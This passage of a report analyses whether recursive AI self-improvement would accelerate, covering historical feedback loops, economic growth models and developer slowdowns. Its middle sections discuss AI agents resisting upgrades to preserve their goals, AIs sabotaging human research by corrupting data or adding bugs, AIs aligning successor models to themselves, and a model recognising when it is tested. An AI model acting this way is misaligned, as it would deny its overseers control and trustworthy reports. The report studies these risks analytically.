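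Yudkowsky answered that there was a feedback loop but it was too weak. Suppose Engelbart expected better software to make writers 20 per cent more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into dealing with the typewriter. The real gain would then be 2 per cent, since the hard part of writing is thinking of something good to say. The feedback also depends on productivity at making better tools, which may have risen even less than productivity in general.

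A small team also relies on advances made by others. If it makes only 1 per cent of the advances it uses, a 50 per cent gain in its own productivity speeds up its progress by only half a per cent. Yudkowsky joked that things would have been different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

Hanson thought that Yudkowsky was underrating the tools. He doubted that modern computers made office workers only 10 per cent more productive than those in 1950, especially at building better computer tools. He also asked why only changes to the mind should count as recursive, when so many inventions expand what people can improve.

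Yudkowsky's explanation is plausible, but he chose its numbers to illustrate the point, and he was explaining a result he already knew. Any loop that died out can be called too weak after the fact. Still, his explanation gives considerable support to the view that special conditions are needed. On his account, it wasn't enough for a talented team to deliberately use its products to improve those products, and a self-sustaining loop would need something that could do most of the work that people and the outside world were doing.

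### Bacteria, compilers and chips

Engelbart's team was small and short of money. Systems that have kept improving for a long time, with ample opportunity to become recursive, are better tests of the general claim.

Evolution is the oldest of these. Organisms can evolve traits that affect how well they go on evolving, which biologists call the evolution of evolvability. Sex is one example, because it brings together useful mutations that arose in different individuals. A smaller example comes from twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that Richard Lenski began growing in 1988. Several of them evolved mutation rates far above their ancestor's and adapted somewhat faster than the others. But the bacteria's fitness gains slowed over 50,000 generations, and in at least one of the fast-mutating populations later mutations brought the mutation rate back down, since most mutations do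 harm.

Evolution sometimes improves the process of evolving, but it has no way of aiming at this. Selection favours a gene for what it does now, and any benefit to the search for later improvements is mostly a side effect. As a result, little of each gain feeds back into the process of evolving.

An optimising compiler is a clearer example because the feedback is easy to calculate. A compiler turns a programmer's code into instructions that a machine can run, and an optimising compiler also makes those instructions faster. Since it is a program, it can compile its own code. This usually speeds it up only once, because the faster version makes exactly the same choices.

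Yudkowsky considered a compiler that runs out of time before trying every possible speed-up, so that a faster version would find more. If the first round makes it 20 per cent faster and each later round adds a fifth of the previous round's gain, the total gain rises from 20 to 24 to 24.8 per cent and never exceeds 25. In this report's terms, the loop has a reproduction number of 0.2. It is recursive, but the later rounds add very little. The 1980s program EURISKO, which could rewrite its own rules of thumb, also ran out of improvements.

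Computer chips look like a much better example of recursive self-improvement. No engineer could lay out billions of transistors by hand, so each generation of chips depends on software running on earlier ones. If recursive self-improvement were bound to accelerate, the doublings in the number of transistors on a chip should have come closer together, but for decades they kept coming about every two years.

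Yudkowsky's explanation was that the engineers hadn't sped up. If they had been running on the chips they designed, and chips took eighteen months to double in speed, the next doubling would have taken nine months and the one after that four and a half. The whole series adds up to three years, after which chip speed would be infinite. He used this calculation to show how much of the steady trend might depend on human brains staying the same. He didn't believe the figure itself, which ignores physical limits and rising difficulty.

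### The rising cost of progress

Even steady improvement in chips took more and more outside help. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. It also found falling research productivity in farming and medicine. Across the US economy, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, but economic growth had not sped up.

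This is strong evidence against the idea that improvement automatically sustains itself. Researchers in the 2010s had far better computers, instruments and theories than those of the 1970s. If these had made up for the rising difficulty of the work, a constant number of researchers could have kept up the pace, but companies had to keep hiring more.

The same record can look encouraging, though. Twenty doublings make a chip about a million times as dense, but the research effort behind each doubling rose only about 18-fold. Yudkowsky similarly noted that computing power had doubled faster than Intel's spending on research. If chips could have done researchers' jobs, and a million times the computing power had produced even a hundred times as much research, the industry could easily have met the rising demand for it. But chips helped only with layout and simulation, and people did the rest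 of the work.

Which reading is more relevant to AI depends partly on why research productivity fell. Bloom and colleagues' title suggests that the remaining ideas are harder to find, in which case AI systems doing research would face the same problem. Yudkowsky suspected that the cause was largely social, and that the average scientist contributes less as a field gets more crowded. A small number of very capable AI systems might avoid this. It is hard to separate the two explanations using the data on chips, because the number of researchers and the difficulty of the work rose together.

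### Fast gains without recursion

Rapid progress can happen without recursion. In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. It began with only the rules, playing random moves. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

AlphaGo Zero used a neural network to suggest moves and a search program to look ahead from them. The search usually found better moves than the network's first suggestions, so the training program adjusted the network to match the search. The improved network then guided a better search. This was a kind of feedback, because the program's skill helped it gain more skill. But the program didn't redesign its learning method, and being good at Go wouldn't have helped it do so. Its progress levelled off as it got stronger.

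Yudkowsky later used AlphaGo Zero as evidence that an AI could quickly surpass human ability without recursive self-improvement. It played better by discarding centuries of human knowledge about Go, which also challenged Hanson's view that ability comes from accumulating many small insights. Hanson replied that researchers had gained one more general tool, and that an AI with abilities as broad as a person's might need a great many such tools. Go also has exact rules, a clear winner and an unlimited supply of practice games, all of which most research lacks.

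The example shows that speed is a poor test of the attractor view. An AI might improve quickly only because someone found a simple method that works, while a recursive loop like the compiler's might produce little improvement.

### How common runaway feedback has been

Evolution, science, computer tools and chip-making all have feedback, which supports the claim that feedback is common. But the historical record does not show that it usually leads to runaway growth. Farming and industry each raised the growth rate, which then settled at a new level for a long time, and the chip industry needed more and more researchers to keep improving at a constant pace.

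None of these cases tests Yudkowsky's central claim, because in none of them did the main source of new ideas redesign itself. Critics can fairly object that he is predicting from a situation that has never occurred, though he can fairly reply that the failure of weaker loops is little evidence about a stronger one. The cases do show that a loop has to return a large share of its gains to the process that produced them, and that most improving systems return far less.

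Yudkowsky agreed. He wrote that a weak AI trying to improve itself would achieve little, just as a mouse would do no better than chance at redesigning mice. In 2013 he estimated that the minimum needed for an intelligence explosion was far more than an improved compiler but well short of many fast-running copies of an AI as able as von Neumann. On this view, self-improvement is an attractor only for systems past a threshold, which is a much narrower claim than the LessWrong commenter's claim about every improving system. Evolution has been improving organisms for billions of years, but by Yudkowsky's count only a handful of those improvements made evolution better at improving organisms.

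## Whether AI systems or their developers would choose it

Unlike evolution, which can't aim at becoming a better search process, an AI system or its developers could aim at building better AI. If they would nearly always choose to, the rarity of strong feedback in nature would be little evidence that it would be rare in AI.

### Why an AI might want to improve itself

The standard argument comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He considered agents, meaning systems that choose actions to reach a goal. Whether an agent is trying to win chess games or cure a disease, it will do better if it plans well and doesn't waste computing time. It can alter its own software or hardware, and because such changes last, they help with everything it does afterwards. Omohundro concluded that agents with almost any goal would want to improve themselves, even if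 nobody had asked them to.

This assumes that the agent's goal is stable and extends far enough into the future for an improvement to be worth making. A program whose only aim is to translate the page in front of it gains nothing from spending a month redesigning itself. The agent must also be able to change itself and be confident that the improved version will still have the same goal. Omohundro expected agents to care a great deal about keeping their goals. In his example, an agent that loves books would refuse a change that made it enjoy burning them, because its future self would destroy the things it now values.

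His own argument therefore implies that an agent has a reason to refuse some upgrades. Suppose an agent has a probability p of reaching its goal as it is, and an improved version with the same goal would have a higher probability q. Let s be the probability that the goal survives the change, and assume that a version with a different goal would do nothing to achieve the original one. The agent should then improve itself only if s × q is greater than p.

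If an agent is certain that its goal would survive a change (s = 1), as Omohundro's conclusion requires, any improvement is worth making. If the change would raise its chance of success from p = 0.5 to q = 0.9 with its goal intact, s has to be above about 0.56. With q still at 0.9, an agent that already expects to succeed 85 per cent of the time would need to be more than 94 per cent sure that its goal would survive. An agent with only a 5 per cent chance of success would accept the change even if its goal had a 10 per cent chance of surviving.

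### Salib's objection

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, law professor Salib (2024) argues that an AI would usually have good reason to doubt that its goals would survive self-improvement. He starts from the usual argument that advanced AI could endanger people. A very capable system could have almost any goal, most goals would give it reasons to seize resources and avoid being shut down, and nobody knows how to make its goals reliably match those of its creators, which is known as the alignment problem. He points out that all of this also applies when the creator is an AI. He writes of AI systems having fears and reasons, but his argument requires only that they act as if they did.

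Salib argues that a trained system may not value what its training rewarded. An AI that trained its successor with the same scoring rule its developers used to train it might therefore fail to pass on its own values, so reusing the rule may give it no advantage over human developers. In one experiment he cites, researchers trained an AI to open chests in a virtual world that always had more chests than keys. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It had apparently learned to value keys as well as chests.

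The same thing could happen between one AI and the next. In Salib's illustration, developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it comes to value bending metal. It trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting clips is faster and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but to the first AI it is a rival that wastes metal. To prevent this, the first AI would have to identify its own goals among billions of parameters and pass them on, a problem human researchers haven't solved either.

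Whether an AI holds back also depends on which abilities it gains first. It will go ahead if it can improve itself before it can recognise the danger, and it has no reason to wait if it has already solved alignment. Salib thinks AI will most likely learn to recognise the danger first, then to improve itself, and only later to solve alignment, because each step is harder than the last. Most people can understand why a more capable AI might be dangerous, few can improve on the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts a plateau at roughly human-level ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

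If AI systems have any reluctance to improve themselves, it hasn't prevented rapid progress so far. Models already do better than most people at many programming tasks, and progress has not levelled off. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This doesn't refute Salib's account of what an AI would choose, because developers, not AI systems, still mostly decide whether to train the next model.

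### Safer upgrades and indifferent agents

Salib's objection is strongest when self-improvement means training a new model. Some other methods look safer for the AI, such as running more copies of itself with identical parameters. Salib answers that the AI's goals would probably refer to itself, since training usually rewards a system for what it does rather than for what others do. If an AI wants to bend as much metal as possible itself, a copy would compete with it. He adds that large groups often behave in ways that none of their members intended.

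Faster hardware is another option. Salib accepts that this is less risky, but says it could require conspicuous projects such as building a chip factory, and that a much faster AI might develop new priorities. These difficulties matter less when the developers want the upgrade too. Companies already buy the chips, run many copies of their models and give them better tools.

An AI could also make small changes and test each one before keeping it. If every change had a 99 per cent chance of preserving its goals, a single change would usually be worth the risk. But if the risks were independent and the tests missed the failures, the goals would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 changes. Small changes help only if the AI can detect a shift in its goals and reverse it.

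Salib allows that an AI might gladly accept replacement by a successor that shared its highest priorities perfectly. An AI with no lasting goals would have nothing to protect, but it would also have little to gain from improving itself, so this possibility weakens both Omohundro's argument for self-improvement and Salib's argument against it.

An AI might also expect its developers to replace it within months whatever it does. It would then have almost no chance of reaching its goal itself, so helping to design its successor could be better than refusing. Salib suggests that AI systems might instead sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs, and perhaps cooperate by letting one another inspect their code. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns of a point at which AI systems could sabotage research and "align the next model to themselves". Once they could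 align the next model, Salib's main reason for them to hold back would no longer apply.

Omohundro identified a real incentive for AI systems to improve themselves, but other incentives can outweigh it. Nobody can tell what an AI would choose without knowing its goals and how likely they are to survive a change. His argument therefore gives little support to the idea that every capable agent ends up improving itself.

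### A loop that no AI has to want

The loop can also form when the AI has no preference either way. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI research is made up of tasks, and that AI will speed up its own development as developers automate them. He pictures AI as a large collection of services, each doing a particular job, such as translating text or developing new services. One service might clean training data while another tests designs for new models, and better versions of either would help people build better versions of both. The technology as a whole would improve recursively without any single program rewriting itself or having a goal of doing so.

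On this view, people can set goals and monitor the results without carrying out each step. Drexler expects self-modifying agents to become easier to build but less useful, because by then the services could already provide very advanced abilities. Salib's objection doesn't apply to such a system, because he excludes tools that have no awareness of their own goals. He does warn that people could use these tools to improve AI, and that this would be a serious danger.

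AI companies already use AI for some of the work of improving AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that companies have for years used AI models to make calculations on their chips more efficient and to write code for filtering data, and he calls these uses "mundane and unremarkable" (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Companies probably adopted each one to save time or money, and together they form a feedback loop.

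Developers have strong reasons to delegate more of AI development to AI. Anthropic says that doing so is speeding up its work. A company that falls behind can lose customers, investors and its best researchers to competitors, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026). OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This target shows that a leading company is deliberately building AI to improve AI and expects it to be worthwhile, though OpenAI may miss the date, and such a researcher might not make progress self-sustaining.

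Academics as well as companies are interested in recursive self-improvement. The magazine Foom reported that researchers from both groups would hold the first formal workshop on the subject in April 2026, at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference. The organisers expected more than 500 people. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told the magazine it was "unconscionable" that this was happening at all, and complained that researchers were treating the subject like an obscure mathematical problem. Mingchen Zhuge, one of the organisers, agreed that the workshop could emphasise safety more clearly, but said the field was at an early stage and the organisers wanted to encourage many methods of improving AI skills.

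The workshop is weaker evidence than OpenAI's target, because attending takes little commitment and its subject was broad. Still, it suggests that many researchers now see recursive self-improvement as an ordinary research goal. If "attractor" means that many development paths lead people to build the loop, developers' behaviour supports the claim much better than Omohundro's argument does.

### How much developers hold back

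Developers can also choose to go more slowly. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The company had used the time to move more staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

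Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on the capabilities of future models, with safety research exempt. He recommended that the law require all leading companies to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, but that pause wouldn't slow recursive self-improvement much if the company's own researchers could still use the models.

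According to WPXI, Amodei described six weeks as a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that in the group's model the resulting delay in dangerous capabilities has a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Postponing one training run has little effect in the model because the rest of the company's research continues.

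The 14-day wait could matter more, since it would apply to every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up as progress accelerated, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model of AI progress and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. Even during the wait, researchers can use the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. All these figures depend on a model of future progress, and Lifland says the uncertainty is high.

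Critics have questioned how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or could check when training began. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. The newsletter accepts that a delay probably happened, because a false statement in a share filing carries legal risk. Investors didn't appear to see the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of Amodei's announcement, though index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

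Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens the plan to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. After Anthropic called in June for the option of a slowdown, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of one and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The later delay counts slightly against the strongest form of that claim.

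OpenAI had also paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests, after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, 80,000 Hours reports. The testers then said that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, partly because it recognised about half the time that it was in a test. OpenAI released it anyway. Managers at both companies were willing to lose weeks of training time, which suggests that the pressure to continue can be resisted. But neither company gave up automating its research, and both decided for themselves when to resume.

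### Competition and trust

Companies might hold back for longer if they didn't fear losing to their rivals. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter (reprinted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) saying that companies and countries faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

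Two situations from game theory could produce this behaviour. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by continuing whatever the others do, so it would break a promise to stop even if it trusted the others to keep theirs. In a stag hunt, each company prefers to stop if the others stop, and continues only because it fears they won't. Salib suggests that AI development may be a stag hunt, because companies that fear a disaster would prefer that nobody built the dangerous system.

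In June, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But it also warned that developers would have an enormous incentive to break an agreement in secret, because whoever continued could take the lead, and that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. If reliable checks could remove the fear of cheating, developers might feel much less pressure to pursue recursive self-improvement. If they would still rather race, checks would help only when backed by penalties.

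The fear of losing to China may be exaggerated as well. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are about six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American advances. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to learn from and would probably slow down too, though not necessarily by as much. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) nevertheless rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

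## When feedback outweighs diminishing returns

Even if developers use AI as much as possible for AI research, progress will slow down unless better AI adds research effort faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find. Economists have an equation for this balance, and several groups have tried to estimate its parameters.

### Jones's equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research improves technology. Toby Ord, of Oxford University, gives its central equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* as:

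dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the pace at which it improves, L is research effort and δ is a constant.

The exponent λ measures the returns to parallel effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. Economists usually assume λ is below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only 41 per cent.

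The other exponent contains β, the strength of diminishing returns. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β), which makes the effect of β easier to see. If the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate when β is 1 and cuts it by 16 per cent when β is 0.25. In either case, a company that wants steady growth has to keep hiring, as the chip industry did.

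Now suppose that AI does all the research. Better algorithms let the same chips do more of it, so research effort becomes L = C × A, where C is the company's compute. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises with A whenever λ is greater than β. When efficiency doubles, the AI workforce doubles too, which on its own would raise the growth rate by 41 per cent if λ is again 0.5. If β is 0.25, harder research reduces that increase to 19 per cent. If β is 1, harder research leaves the growth rate 29 per cent lower than before the doubling.

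The step L = C × A assumes that a gain in algorithmic efficiency is worth a proportional increase in researchers. But algorithmic efficiency is about training, and more efficient training gives a company a more capable model rather than more copies of the old one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) derive the same condition in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, but they call this assumption "potentially questionable". Ord points out that the equation describes a growing workforce, not rising intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself smarter.

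The assumption can also overstate the feedback. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the elasticity of research capacity with respect to technology is the smaller of two rates: the rate at which effective compute grows, and the rate at which the bottleneck from human-only tasks eases as their share shrinks. Growth accelerates only if λ times this elasticity exceeds β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the simple condition predicts acceleration, but if the elasticity is 0.5, the product is 0.3, which is less than β, and growth slows.

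### Growth on either side of the threshold

The exponent 1 + λ − β plays the same role as p in the simple model of explosive growth described earlier, with the difference that people can try to measure its parts. If A starts at 1 and the constants are set to 1, dA/dt = A^p gives these values:

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
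| 1.99 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |

With p = 0.5, A equals (1 + t/2)², which grows forever, but at a falling percentage rate. With p = 1, growth is exponential. With p = 1.5, A equals 1/(1 − t/2)², which approaches infinity as t approaches 2. At t = 1, the highest of the three values is less than twice the lowest, so someone with rough measurements of AI progress could easily fail to tell the curves apart.

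The equation could describe a long period of real growth even if some limit later takes over. Growth can also accelerate forever without an asymptote. Ord's example is dA/dt = A × ln(A), which might apply if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Starting from A = 2, A reaches about 103 at time 1.9 and its growth rate keeps rising, but A remains finite at every later time. Ord also argues that an asymptote is impossible if each round of self-improvement takes some minimum time.

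Papers on this subject define r in two ways. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, and his co-authors use it for the ratio λ/β, while Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, so the threshold for acceleration is r = 1 under either definition, but their values usually differ elsewhere. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.05. From here on, r means the ratio.

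### Estimating the returns to research

We can estimate r before AI does all the research from what human researchers have achieved. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the growth in research effort must exactly offset diminishing returns. In that case, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If effort doubles every two years and efficiency doubles every year, r is 2.

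In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) explain the threshold with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers its efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run two copies. Suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18. Even with more copies working, these doublings take three months and then four and a half, so progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling instead takes three papers, and each later doubling takes 50% more papers than the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and the endless series adds up to eight months.

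Research gets harder in both versions. The outcome depends on whether each doubling takes more or less than twice as many papers as the last, because the workforce doubles each time. The value of r is about 0.6 in the fizzle and about 1.7 in the explosion.

The best real data came from Epoch AI's study of image recognition. From 2012 to 2022, the efficiency of training these systems doubled about every nine months. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field, and its central estimate for r was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

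Eth and Davidson then raised the estimate to a range of about 1 to 4. The image-recognition figure leaves out improvements made after pretraining, and it counts gains in training efficiency but not the extra abilities those gains make possible. They thought including each of these might double r. They then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2, because software had improved during years of fast-growing compute and might improve more slowly without that growth.

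That range runs from a clear fizzle to a clear explosion. The adjustments behind it are as large as anything in the data and rest mostly on judgement. Eth and Davidson concluded that acceleration was "at least decently likely" if hardware stayed fixed and nobody intervened, which is about as much as their evidence can support.

The formula is also open to doubt because it assumes that each doubling of research effort produces a fixed number of doublings in software. Eth and Davidson defend this by pointing to transistors and solar panels, whose costs fell for decades by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubled. But those savings came partly from manufacturing experience, and Eth and Davidson accept that their evidence is mostly indirect. They also note that r must eventually fall to zero, because a fixed set of chips can do only so much, however good the software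 is.

Progress might look fast even while it is fizzling out. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, each later doubling would take 35 per cent longer than the one before, but software would still become about 30 times better in a little under a year.

### Davidson and Houlden's forecasts

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden used these returns to forecast how far and how fast software might improve. They imagined a company that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. From then on, AI does all the research and the company's compute stays fixed. Their equation weights thinking and experimental compute equally, so doubling the AI workforce helps less than in the simple model.

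They started from the image-recognition estimate and adjusted it in steps:

| Reason for the adjustment | Value of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after pretraining | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger clusters, where easy improvements may be waiting | 1.7 |
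| Software gets closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

The result depends heavily on individual steps. For example, the allowance for more capable models doubles r. Davidson and Houlden chose that factor of two as a compromise between estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Without the allowance, r would be about 0.6 and progress would slow down.

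To allow for such errors, they let r vary from 0.4 to 3.6 (a third of 1.2 to three times 1.2), treating equal percentage changes as equally likely. This put r above 1, where progress would accelerate, with a probability of about 60 per cent. That figure depends mostly on the centre and width they chose for the range.

They then ran many simulations with different values and found about a 60 per cent chance that software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in a single year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would produce more than ten. A "year of progress" means a year at recent rates, including gains from both software and compute. They attribute half of recent progress to each, so software would have to improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of progress in one year.

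Most of that speed need not come from feedback. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the new AI workforce would immediately speed up software progress by a factor of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. A year at eight times the old pace would bring four years of progress without any further acceleration. With their median values, each doubling at first takes about 97 per cent as long as the one before, so progress accelerates very gently. It later slows down because the model steadily lowers r as software approaches its limits.

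Those limits are the least certain part of the model. Davidson and Houlden guess that training could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before reaching them. They compared AI training with a human lifetime of learning, then added possible gains from better data and better learning methods than the brain's. They call the whole model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and don't put much faith in its specific numbers. The model is more useful for showing that a company could have a sudden jump in speed without a self-sustaining acceleration, or the reverse.

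Newer estimates of r are similar. Chan and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The 90 per cent ranges were 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third excludes a fizzle. Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling would then take 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling took four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half, provided r stayed the same and nothing else slowed it.

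A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery. Whether growth accelerates depends on the ratio of λ to β, and how quickly it does so depends on the difference between them. With the same ratio but a λ of 0.6, as Davidson and Houlden use, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years.

Chan and colleagues list further reasons for caution. Compute and software improved together, so some gains attributed to software may have depended on larger computers, which would make r look too high. Leaving out improvements made after pretraining could make r look too low. Counting published researchers is a crude measure of effort. Economists have tested these equations on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

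### Multiplying along loops and adding them up

Cunningham and colleagues built a more general model, which doesn't assume that AI does all the research. Two of them explain in a note for METR (2026) that they want to forecast whether AI capabilities will accelerate. Their model represents AI development as a set of arrows from causes to effects, each with an elasticity. If 1 per cent more capable AI speeds up algorithmic discovery by 0.8 per cent, that arrow's elasticity is 0.8.

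The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. The main loop runs from algorithmic efficiency to AI capability and then to the pace of new algorithmic improvements. A separate loop runs directly from existing algorithms to new ones, since earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder. The sum of the loops' strengths is the percentage change in the pace of improvement when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. If the sum is above 1, the pace rises by a larger percentage than efficiency does, so efficiency's growth rate goes up, and if it is below 1, the growth rate falls.

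Suppose the direct loop has a strength of 0.4, and 1 per cent better algorithms make AI 0.5 per cent more capable. With the elasticity of 0.8 for the last arrow, the total strength is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, so progress slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and that elasticity rises to 1.4, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.1, so progress accelerates. Jones's equation with AI researchers is a special case in which the direct loop has a strength of 1 − β and the loop through AI has a strength of λ, giving the same total as before, 1 + λ − β.

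The strengths of the arrows in a loop multiply, so one very weak arrow can make the whole loop ineffective, although a strong arrow can make up for a fairly weak one. The effects of different loops add up, so several loops can accelerate progress together when none could do so alone.

Loops through the economy matter because better AI earns more money, which pays for more compute and data, which improve AI further. When more than one thing accumulates in this way, simple addition no longer works, so Cunningham and colleagues use a rule from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), a working paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek. The rule uses a table showing how much a 1 per cent increase in each thing speeds up the growth of every other. Feedback outweighs diminishing returns when the table's largest eigenvalue, a measure of the feedback's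 overall strength, exceeds 1.

Suppose 1 per cent better algorithms raise the pace of algorithmic improvement by 0.6 per cent and the pace at which the company adds chips by 0.5 per cent. Suppose also that 1 per cent more chips raise the pace of adding chips by 0.6 per cent and the pace of algorithmic improvement by 0.5 per cent. Growth from either loop alone would fade, because a 1 per cent gain raises the loop's own pace by only 0.6 per cent. But when algorithms and chips both rise by 1 per cent, the pace of each rises by 1.1 per cent, and growth accelerates. The economic loops are slower, because companies have to earn or raise the money and then build data centres.

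The model also separates narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which are useful across the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the main loop to accelerate. AI could therefore keep getting better at making training more efficient while its usefulness to a hospital or a building firm rose much more slowly.

An acceleration can also be temporary, because elasticities change. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the compute for that process to almost zero, total efficiency at most doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst a "growth spurt". They expect these to be common, since AI will probably help with some parts of model training much more than others.

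### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues rearranged their condition into three numbers whose product must exceed 1, to test whether the main loop is already strong enough.

The first is the return to research, which corresponds to r. They take an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. They assume that research effort has also been tripling, because AI companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. Equal growth rates give a return of 1.

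Another quantity in their equation is how much AI capability rises when algorithms improve. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Across past models, doubling training compute was associated with a gain of about 4.5 points. Since doubling algorithmic efficiency should have the same effect as doubling compute, they assume it also adds 4.5 points. In their equation, this corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5.

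The remaining number is how much research effort rises with each point on the index. With the other numbers at 1 and 6.5, it has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. When efficiency doubles, the resulting 4.5 points have to roughly double the company's research effort, or progress will slow as the research gets harder. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

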